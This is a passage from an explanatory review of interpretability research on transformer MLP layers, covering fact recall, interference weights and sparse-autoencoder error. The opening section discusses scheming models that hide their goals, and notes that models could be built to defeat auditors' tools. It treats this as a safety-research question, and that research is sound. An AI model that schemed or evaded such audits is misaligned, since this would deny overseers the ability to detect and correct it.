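All of these successes involved finding something, but many people want to use interpretability to become confident that a model has no dangerous tendencies. The main concern is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others.

An explanation of part of a model can rule out scheming only if scheming would have shown up in that part. Suppose researchers fully understand a random 90% of a model's components, and scheming depends on three components. If understanding any one of the three would reveal the scheming, the chance of missing it is 0.1%, because all three would have to be in the unexplained 10%. If researchers would have to understand all three to recognize it, the chance of missing it is 27%. In practice, the explained components are not a random sample, because researchers explain the easiest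 ones first.

The skeptics in the dialogue doubted that even a complete account of a model would show whether it was scheming. The account might be a huge program in which every variable has a clear meaning and every step makes sense, but the steps together amount to scheming in a way no one foresaw. They thought it unlikely that such evidence would ever lower their odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, which would take someone from a probability of 10% to about 1.1%. Nanda agreed with them about at least one version of this goal. He thought that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require a list that was something like 99.9% complete.

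One hope is that explanations could rule out a dangerous behavior while recovering much less of a model's performance. People who read a model's written reasoning can often rule out certain plans without understanding how the model produced the text. A list of features might let them do the same, since a complicated scheme would presumably involve some recognizable concepts. Greenblatt wanted researchers to test this idea but saw no particular reason to expect the list to capture the interesting features. The pragmatic position similarly assumes that whatever matters most for safety is in the legible structure and not in the long tail.

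Finding evidence of scheming is a more realistic goal. If researchers understood a model well enough to construct an input that made it try to take over, they would have that evidence regardless of how much of the loss their explanation recovered. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

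A method's failure to find something is stronger evidence of absence if the method usually finds what is there, but that success rate is hard to measure. Researchers can train models to have hidden goals and check whether auditors discover them, as Shone and Dunlap did with hidden behaviors. But if the model builders may use only simple training methods, the goals could be much easier to find than ones that arose naturally. If they may use any method, they can design the model to defeat the auditors' tools, including tools that would have caught a model whose scheming arose naturally.

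## Recalling facts as a test case

Factual recall is a good test case for comparing the four accounts because the answers are easy to check, researchers can collect thousands of similar prompts, and many researchers think MLP layers do most of the recall. For example, anyone can check whether a language model correctly completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". But nothing about the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so the model has to store the connection, and a set of such connections may follow no general rule. A lookup could therefore be hard to interpret even in a network without superposition or machine bias.

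### Memories, knowledge neurons and edits

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer has almost the same equation as a key-value memory, an older type of network component that stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. The memory compares its input with every key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the input. In an MLP layer, a neuron's reading vector acts as the key and its output vector as the value. The only difference is that the memory normalizes its weights to add up to 1.

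The equation is the same for a layer with random weights, so it can't show what a trained layer stores. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. They found recognizable patterns for many keys, but a layer's top prediction usually differed from that of every neuron in it. Interest in these neurons has since returned, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

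Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, and gave the name "knowledge neurons" to those that mattered for several phrasings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) applied similar interventions to questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice. These experiments show that certain neurons influence an answer, but the fact could still be stored elsewhere, because a neuron may only pass on information retrieved in earlier layers.

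Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to locate facts using causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally, then with random noise added to the vectors for its subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. During the noisy run, they restored the activations at one place to their values from the normal run and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject, had a large effect.

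They then developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the second matrix of one of these layers. Let k be the vector of neuron activations at the subject, and v the output that would make the model state the new fact. ROME replaces W₂ with

W₂ + (v − W₂k)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying this matrix by k gives exactly v. ROME chooses the vector u so that the edit has little effect on the output for other typical activations. After one such edit, a model's output described the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

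The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found, fact by fact, almost no relation between the layers that tracing identified and the layers where edits worked best. An edit only has to change the model's answer. If the old fact adds 5 to the logit of "Paris", an edit elsewhere that adds 9 to the logit of "Rome" will succeed and leave the old fact intact. Nanda, commenting on the work described below, wrote that ROME inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones".

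In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how a fact reaches the end of the prompt. They blocked attention between chosen positions and found that two transfers to the final position were critical, first of information about the relation ("plays the sport of") and then of information about the subject. By the second transfer, the early layers have added many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream at the subject's last token. It was still unknown how the MLP layers look up these attributes.

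### From an athlete's name to a sport

The most thorough attempt to find out is *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts from Google DeepMind. The researchers wanted to understand a computation in superposition neuron by neuron, and they expected fact recall to be a good example. A model predicts text better when it stores more facts, and it never has to recall facts about Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, so it can use the same neurons for both without interference.

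They chose Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model gave the correct sport a probability above 50% for every athlete, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

The Google DeepMind team first removed everything the task did not need. An attention head in layer 16 (counting from 0) reads the sport at the last token of the name. The team replaced this head and everything after it with a linear classifier built from the model's own weights, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the text before the name and averaged out all attention from layer 2 onward. Accuracy was still as high as 94% with enough MLP layers left in, and 85% if they stopped after layer 6.

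For names of two tokens, the researchers could also reduce the first two layers to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. This left an unusually clean problem for the field, which was to explain how five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, turned this sum into a choice between three sports. The layers came from a real language model, and the choice was correct about 86% of the time.

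### Two hypotheses that failed

The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each detect full names in a single step, like the imaginary Michael Jordan neuron, and then add all the facts the model has stored about the person. A neuron could do this for several athletes, and several neurons could do it for the same athlete, so this is a form of superposition. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis.

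If each neuron works directly from the two names, layers 2 to 6 should not depend on one another. The researchers cut the connections between pairs of these layers by replacing what one layer passed to the other with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This alone is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might only be making a trivial change that later layers rely on, such as doubling the surname's vector.

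The team also tested nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his college, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They ablated each neuron separately and recorded how much the probability of each correct answer changed. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, even though recognizing his name is the same task each time and should depend on the same neurons. The only moderate correlation was between the year the NBA drafted him and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

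Their third test measured how far a neuron responds to a combination of names instead of to each name separately. Let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the surname is Jordan. With E for the neuron's average activation, the measure is

E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

A neuron that outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that adds 1 for each matching name scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because it does not combine the names. If the hypothesis were right, the neurons that directly affect the choice of sport would produce this score with their own activation functions. At the median, those functions produced only about 23% of it. The rest was already present in the neurons' inputs, so earlier layers had done most of the combining. Nanda did not want to rely too heavily on such a complicated experiment, but together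 with the other two it makes a good case against the hypothesis.

The second hypothesis was that the first few layers "hash" the name and later layers map each hashed name to a sport. Hashing turns a name into a vector that looks random and has little in common with the vectors of similar names. This would help because Michael Jordan and Michael Smith share half of their input, which isn't evidence that they play the same sport.

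Pure hashing treats all names alike, so classifiers should not be able to detect the sport until the lookup begins. But classifiers trained on the stream became steadily more accurate from one layer to the next, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also had larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure hashing cannot explain. One of its predictions did succeed, in that the outputs of most layers were 60% to 70% of the way to having no trace of the sum of two names.

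The researchers concluded that the strong form of this hypothesis is false and that a weaker form may be partly true, but they had trouble testing the weaker form. In one experiment, they took each athlete's vector and removed every part that could be built from the other athletes' vectors. A neuron that detected baseball players still did better than chance on what was left (60% versus 50%), which suggested that it responded to something unique to each athlete. They later realized that noise could produce the same result. If every baseball player's vector is a shared baseball direction plus noise, the removal leaves some of the shared direction behind.

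This baseball neuron, in layer 5, was the clearest readable part the researchers found. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Part of what the neuron did was amplify evidence of baseball already in the stream, but it still separated the athletes fairly well (83%) when they removed that evidence.

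On ordinary text, the neuron also fired on the "External" of "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so they judged that it probably had several meanings. The neuron lowers the logit of "football" as well as raising that of "baseball", and a reader suggested that it fires on "goal" because American football has no goalkeepers, which would make the word evidence against football. This does not explain "External Links", but Cammarata now believes researchers often missed connections of this kind.

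### A list with nothing behind it

The team spent six to seven months of full-time work on the project and essentially gave up on understanding the mechanism. In the fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that there may have been nothing further to find. It uses the term "microfeature" for a feature that applies to one example, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature, such as "contains a vertical edge", applies to many examples and can help with new ones. If a task is pure memorization, no available macrofeature helps with it, because such a feature would also help guess the answers for unseen names. Computing meaningful intermediate steps would therefore not help a network solve the task.

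We can still describe each neuron exactly by listing its activation for every name. The network's answer is the sum of these lists. In the made-up example below, neurons 1 and 2 push toward basketball and neuron 3 pushes toward baseball, so a positive total means basketball.

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total (1 + 2 − 3) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | basketball |
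| Tim Duncan | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | baseball |
| George Brett | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | baseball |

All four answers are right, but each neuron fires for athletes from both sports. The best explanation for why neuron 1 fires for James and Judge is that training found numbers that add up to the right answers.

The argument is close to being true by definition, so how far it applies depends on how pure the memorization is. The post also describes memorization with rules of thumb. For example, most English plurals add "s", so one only has to memorize exceptions such as "children". An athlete's name can also hint at their sport, because the surname may belong to one very famous athlete or the name's cultural origin may make some sports more likely. The researchers thought such clues were far too weak to explain the model's accuracy. A reader suggested that models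 might also invent mnemonics. For example, a person could remember that "VA==" stands for "T" in base64 by thinking of "VAT", the abbreviation for value-added tax. A model that stored facts through such coincidences would have intermediate steps, but people might have trouble recognizing them.

Toy models avoid the problem of hidden clues. The team trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels, so no rule of thumb could exist and the researchers had all the data. These networks were no easier to interpret. The team mentioned this result in its first post, and when a reader could not find the experiments in the post it cited, the team explained that it had run several but left them out because the results were all negative. The results support the argument about memorization, because without them the failure with Pythia could have been due to the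 complexity of a language model.

The study of Pythia also had too few examples. Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, while the five MLP layers have about 262 million parameters. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that 1,500 facts are few for 50,000 neurons, and expect the model to know more than 50,000 facts. Many patterns in the neurons' activations could be due to facts the researchers weren't studying.

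They recommend treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector containing the person's attributes, and studying how later layers use that vector. This gives up less than it may seem, because the attributes are easy to read once the lookup is finished. Without the mechanism, though, it is hard to verify that one has found every fact the layers add. About a year later, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and wrote that researchers should try other approaches, such as transcoders. He still thought the conclusion was useful, and it had moved him away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

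### Distributed and readable

More recent work confirms that facts are spread out. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B for the smallest set of layers sufficient to compute an attribute from a name. These sets often skipped layers, and several different sets worked for the same fact. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They can't yet tell whether a model uses the alternative sets in normal operation or whether some are left over from training.

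In their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap cite *Fact Finding* as one reason researchers moved away from neurons. They changed neurons until a model got a fact wrong, then used a tool called the J-lens to interpret those neurons' output vectors. They usually had to change many neurons, so they agree that facts are distributed. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Both results have exceptions, since a fact sometimes depends on fewer neurons and some of the neurons have no clear connection to it. One of their examples is the John neuron.

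We should expect some of this agreement between neurons and facts. If a neuron matters because it raises the logit of "John", its output will look related to "John". The finding is more informative about neurons that affect the answer only through later layers, because their outputs need not make sense to people. It also counts against an extreme form of the machine-bias account, in which the model recalls a fact using thousands of neurons whose outputs are unrelated to it.

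### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies found that no small group of neurons holds a typical fact. *Fact Finding* looked for the procedure that turns a particular name into a particular sport, while Shone and Dunlap asked what the parts of the computation mean.

Both could be right about the same layer, as the table of four athletes illustrates. The neurons in the table have readable outputs that push toward basketball or baseball, so someone who studied them as Shone and Dunlap do would call them related to the fact. But anyone trying to explain why each neuron fires for its particular athletes would find only a list of them. Pythia's baseball neuron is a milder case, because the inputs it fires on also make considerable sense.

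They may also have seen different stages of recall. *Fact Finding* examined layers 2 to 6 of 32, where the model combines the parts of a name. The John neuron is in layer 28, close to the output, where the model may already have found the answer. Other evidence suggests that neurons are harder to interpret in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found early neurons that fired on many unrelated word pairs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that individual neurons almost never picked out a specific pair. A name like Michael Jordan is such a pair. A direct test would apply the 2026 methods to the five layers that the Google DeepMind team could not interpret, and check whether descriptions of the neurons predict which names activate them.

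The superposition account predicts that facts share neurons, and the evidence is consistent with this. The researchers derived a specific mechanism from the account, in which neurons recognize names in a single step, but it failed all three of its tests. A dictionary might still contain an item for "is Michael Jordan". The researchers doubted that this would help much, because the item would show that the model has recognized him but not how the weights did it.

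If the machine-bias account is right, recall should consist of many small contributions with no human meaning. There are many contributions, but their outputs mostly do have a human meaning, and one neuron alone had a noticeable effect on recall for baseball players. The part that is hard to interpret seems to be which names each neuron fires for. This differs from machine bias as usually described, because the facts themselves are arbitrary, and any system that stores the sports of 1,500 athletes has to store that arbitrariness.

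The view that no short explanation exists fits fact recall best, at least for the mechanism. The task itself can be fully described by a list of athletes and answers that anyone can read, which takes up a few hundred bytes plus the names. This list predicts the model's answers but doesn't explain how the weights produce them, and it doesn't help with athletes who aren't on it.

Tigges and colleagues claim that neurons have a few functions that a short description can capture. If this holds for lookups, the neurons that matter for a fact should have recognizable roles, as Shone and Dunlap found. Descriptions of these neurons should also predict when they fire, but this is most likely to fail for lookups. "Promotes baseball, mostly for baseball players" describes Pythia's neuron well, but we can't tell from it which baseball players the neuron will miss.

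## Whether what explanations leave out is structure or noise

Every explanation of an MLP layer so far leaves something out, such as which baseball players Pythia's baseball neuron misses. The omitted part could be noise, because a model that packs many features into a narrow residual stream ends up with useless connections, which an explanation can safely omit. In that case, machine bias would be mostly a harmless side effect of packing. But if the omitted part is responsible for much of the model's performance, the strong form of the machine-bias account becomes more plausible.

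### How packing creates unwanted connections

One virtual weight, for example, is the amount by which the token "IN" directly raises the logit of "E". Training cannot set all of these weights independently if the model has a narrow stream. With 4,096 tokens and a stream of width 256, the about 16.8 million virtual weights from the current token to the next one all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million entries in total. When training sets the weights that matter, many others change as a by-product.

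For example, suppose a stream has only two dimensions, and the directions for "E" and "T" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third token, "utions", must share the same plane, and its direction is (0.71, 0.71). Training gives "IN" the vector (1, 1) because "E" and "T" often follow it. The weights from "IN" to "E" and "T" are then both 1, but the weight from "IN" to "utions" is 1.42, although nothing in the training data favored it.

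Olah and colleagues call such by-products interference weights and describe them as "essentially noise". When they trained the same toy model twice from different random starting weights, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two models were unrelated. They also found signs that useful and interference weights overlap in size in a real model, so researchers can't remove the interference by ignoring small weights. They think the pivotal question for understanding a whole model from its weights may be whether researchers can ignore interference weights.

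What acts as noise on ordinary text can still do harm on other inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

### A word that no path predicts

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a transformer trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 1,024 neurons, and 2.9 million parameters in total. It doesn't rescale the residual stream, so its logits are exactly the sum of the contributions from three paths: directly from the current token, through attention, and through the MLP layer.

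This is the model that completed "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The numbers below are invented, but they show how the sum of the three paths can rank the right token first even when each path ranks a wrong one first.

| Next token | Direct path | Attention | MLP layer | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mrs" | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| "ely" | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| "ATION" | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| "E" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

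With these logits, "E" is about 150 times as likely as "ATION". The contributions to "Mrs" and "ely" don't improve this prediction. They might be useful in other contexts, or they might be noise that the other paths usually cancel. Turner and colleagues could answer this question for one weight, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to a logit, which is the one to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. As far as they know, nobody had previously used the training loss to demonstrate an interference weight in a trained transformer.

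### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how far removing the weight would shift the model's probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a weight w that goes from a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, the scores are

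Effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + c · sw]

where c is 1 if the token is the correct one and 0 otherwise. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny for a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely, so a large weight to such a token has little effect. In the formula for helpfulness, the logarithm is what the other tokens gain when the weight no longer raises this one, and c · sw is what the model loses if this token was correct.

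Suppose that "IN" adds 2 to the logit of "utions", which still has a probability of only 0.01% because other paths lower it. "IN" also adds 1 to the logit of "E", which has a probability of 20% and is correct 20% of the time. Averaged over the occurrences of "IN", the scores are:

| Weight from "IN" to | Size | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utions" | 2 | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |
| "E" | 1 | 0.08 | 0.065 |

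The smaller weight is 400 times as effective. In the real model, the weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight was to "T" and the second most effective was to "E", and the next few were also to sensible continuations in capital letters.

The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to how useful it is. One feature of the MLP layer responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that mainly responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are useless or harmful.

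A third feature fires on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from the position in the text, but position reaches the feature by two routes that almost cancel. The most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, such as indentation. The attention layer signals that the text is a certain kind of code, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on the wrong whitespace. The connections had looked arbitrary, but once the researchers knew which weights mattered, they could see a simple rule.

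### What 331 million weights contribute

To apply the scores to the whole model, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a 4,096-feature transcoder. They then calculated every virtual weight between the 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the features and the logits.

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit | 21 million |
| Token or position | Transcoder feature | 21 million |
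| Transcoder feature | Logit | 17 million |
| Token or position, through one of four heads | Logit | 84 million |
| Token or position, through one of four heads | Transcoder feature | 84 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score in one of four heads | 105 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters they came from. Removing the least effective 45% raised the loss on new text by only about 0.0001 nats. Removing 70% raised it by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, about 2% of the model's loss of 3.38. Most virtual weights can therefore be removed with little effect, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, made the model much worse.

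Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of data because the same weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers scored a random sample of 7,765 weights on a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% were helpful, about 13% did nothing and about 40% were harmful. These shares are not far from what chance would produce, but the positive scores added up to about 13 times the total of the negative ones. In a separate sample, the weights with the largest effects were all helpful, as we would expect if training mainly corrects harmful weights that have a large effect.

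The benefit was also concentrated in a small share of the weights. The top 2.43% accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% for 99%. In the full model, these shares correspond to about 8 million and 45 million weights.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the tiny contributions improve prediction. If the sample is representative, the positive scores of all 331 million weights add up to about 6 nats. The roughly 37 million weights between the top 2.43% and the top 13.6% account for 9% of this, or about 0.55 nats, so each improves the prediction by an average of about 0.000000015 nats. The remaining 86% of weights account for only about 0.06 nats, which is close to the measured increase in loss from removing the least effective 85%. This estimate is uncertain because 2.43% of the sample is only 189 weights, and because the effects of removing several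 weights don't add up exactly.

The result fits both the strong form of the machine-bias account and the weak form, with its millions of simple rules. A gain of 0.55 nats would be large for a language model, so the result looks like what the account predicts. But a tiny average can also come from a clear rule that rarely applies. A weight that improves the prediction by 0.15 nats once in every 10 million tokens also averages 0.000000015 nats per token.

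### Dense computation or the wrong units

Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis", meaning that too many weights matter when they describe it using tokens and transcoder features. They doubt that scoring the weights better would help much, but suspect that describing the model in better units would.

A model might sort tokens into groups, such as languages or parts of speech. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 2,000 can begin one, and the model has learned that a beginning often follows an ending. Describing this rule with a separate weight for each pair of tokens takes 2 million weights, each with a small effect. If the model has a unit for "a word has just ended", the same rule needs only 3,000 weights, with 1,000 going into the unit and 2,000 coming out. A researcher who had only the first description might think the model used millions of separate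 small biases.

The rival reading is that the useful computation is dense, and that no change of units would make most of it simple. The scores can't show which reading is right, but they could help researchers recognize better units, because a much larger share of the weights between better units would be useless. The units that Turner and colleagues used could be improved, since several of the transcoder's features were polysemantic and the four attention heads probably were too.

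It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large models. In a one-layer model, the input tokens and output logits are both readable, and the only MLP layer never receives the output of an earlier one. The model also has 16 vocabulary tokens per residual stream dimension, while GPT-3 has about 4, so they may have different amounts of interference.

The most important limitation for MLP layers is that the transcoder did not reproduce the layer exactly. The researchers added the missing part back at each token to keep the model's predictions the same, but they did not score it. All of these figures therefore leave out any computation in the MLP layer that no feature captures.

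### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to reconstruct. It applies SAEs to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 residual streams, which carry the output of both attention and MLP layers. Earlier work had found that larger SAEs have less error, but that the error seems to level off above zero.

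If x is the model's activation vector, the SAE's error is e = x − SAE(x). Engels and colleagues looked for a single matrix B that made Bx as close as possible to e. Bx typically predicted about half of the error's variance (15% to 72% across SAEs), but it could not have predicted any if the error were random noise unrelated to x. They call the part that Bx predicts the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

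An SAE can miss information that a matrix easily recovers because the SAE can use only a few features per token. For example, if the residual stream always contains the token's position in the sentence, representing that position would take up one of those features at every token.

In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as SAEs grew, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same if the number of active items did not change. Adding each kind of error back to the SAE's output separately restored roughly as much of the model's performance as the error's size would suggest. The nonlinear error is thus useful to the model, and larger dictionaries don't seem to remove it. This makes it a better candidate for machine bias than the interference weights.

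The nonlinear error was also slightly harder to interpret than the linear error. An SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on a readability test. This is weak evidence that the nonlinear error has no human meaning.

The error could also come from the form of the SAE. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that need more than one direction, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with many items, each pointing to a different part. If the items are evenly spaced and one is active at a time, the error can reach 38% of the radius with eight items, but only 4% with 80. A larger SAE may therefore use its extra items to cover the same circle more finely instead of finding new features.

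What an SAE leaves out also depends on the text it is trained on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. Their error was smaller and more purely nonlinear than that of SAEs trained on a broad range of text. So part of what the broad SAEs missed was probably ordinary features that they had no room for.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data that contained no noise. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real models. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of directions and the correct number active at once. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common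 ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

The 29% that these SAEs failed to explain was all structure, so we can't infer from an SAE's error that a model computes with meaningless nudges. TopK did recover 99.9% of the true directions when all of them were equally common.

### Items that are almost always on

Some SAE items fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens, and researchers had suspected that they were accidents of training. Many people would also expect machine bias to look like an item that fires on half of all tokens and has no obvious topic.

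Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they removed the directions of ordinary latents instead, the new SAE still had many dense ones. The dense latents' directions therefore come from the model and not from the way SAEs learn.

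Many of these items also had a function. Some tracked how far the token was from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Of the 100 tokens that one item in the last layer affected most, 98 began with R.

About 40% of the frequently active items in that layer pointed in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The passages that activated them had no clear pattern, and the tokens they promoted were mostly meaningless fragments. But when Sun and colleagues removed one of these directions, the model's confidence in its predictions changed considerably. The change was much smaller when they held the final rescaling of the stream fixed. A vector can have this effect without favoring any token, because it makes the stream longer and the rescaling then shrinks all the logits. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is about 7 times as likely as the second. Halving both logits makes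 it only about 3 times as likely.

This item would fail any test based on what its passages have in common, but its effect has a short description, "makes the model less confident." Removing some other items in the group had almost no effect, and their function is still unknown.

### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and find structure in noise. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner had measured many places, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 places will produce about 50 false alarms.

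*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in which standard methods explained networks with random weights. In one of them, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the earlier test on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, features from the trained model had looked much better than those from a random one, but in this study the gap narrowed in larger models.

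A language model wrote a description of each item and then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the right ones. For the largest model, the scores were about the same with trained and random weights. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still give the same token a similar vector each time. An SAE can therefore find an item that fires on "man", and a language model can describe it correctly. Most items from the random networks responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained model, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. The readability score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more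 from trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged but restricted the SAE by giving each item a random starting direction and letting it move only a limited distance from there (their cosine similarity had to stay at 0.8 or more). These SAEs scored 0.87 for readability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

This restriction still leaves a lot of room to learn, because a vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a part of length 0.6 that can point in any perpendicular direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that one type of SAE explained fell from 85% to 58%. They present the results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

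*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on many randomized copies of a network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). If 7 of 100 copies do, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The researchers applied this test to classifiers that detect the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but the trained network was not significantly better than 100 random copies at any layer. A review that contains the word "terrible" is probably negative, and a random network passes this information along without computing anything useful. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a test on Pythia-160M, the final layers clearly beat the random copies at representing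 the locations of places. The stricter test therefore separates what the layers added from what was already in the words.

Tests that use the model's loss largely avoid this problem. A language model with random weights makes no useful predictions, so an explanation has no performance to recover. We also wouldn't expect its helpful weights to outweigh its harmful ones 13 to 1. This is a good reason to trust the substitution and pruning results more than readability scores.

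A part of a network can be structure rather than noise even if removing it doesn't raise the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who finds A can set B to zero and still get the right output every time, and would probably conclude that B does nothing. Another researcher could find B and conclude the same about A.

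Setting B to 1 while X is 0 reveals the mistake, because the network outputs 1 while the explanation that includes only A predicts 0. The pruning experiments only removed weights or activations, so some of what they removed may have been a backup for what they kept.

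## Whether MLP computation can be rewritten or retrained into readable form

An MLP layer could be hard to read because of the task it performs or because of the form its computation takes. If a network with a readable design predicted text as well as an ordinary one and took about as much compute to train and run, then predicting text would not require unreadable computation, and the difficulty would come from the form. These conditions matter because it is easy to make a network readable by giving up performance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) that anyone could replace a network with a linear regression, which is easy to interpret but performs badly.

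Even a network that met both conditions might compute its answers differently from the network it replaces, just as two programs can sort the same list by different procedures. Such a network would show that language models don't need machine bias, but ordinary ones could still contain a lot of it. Researchers who want to understand an existing model therefore also need evidence that the readable version works in the same way.

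### Making neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes the neurons in a layer compete instead of acting on each one separately:

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

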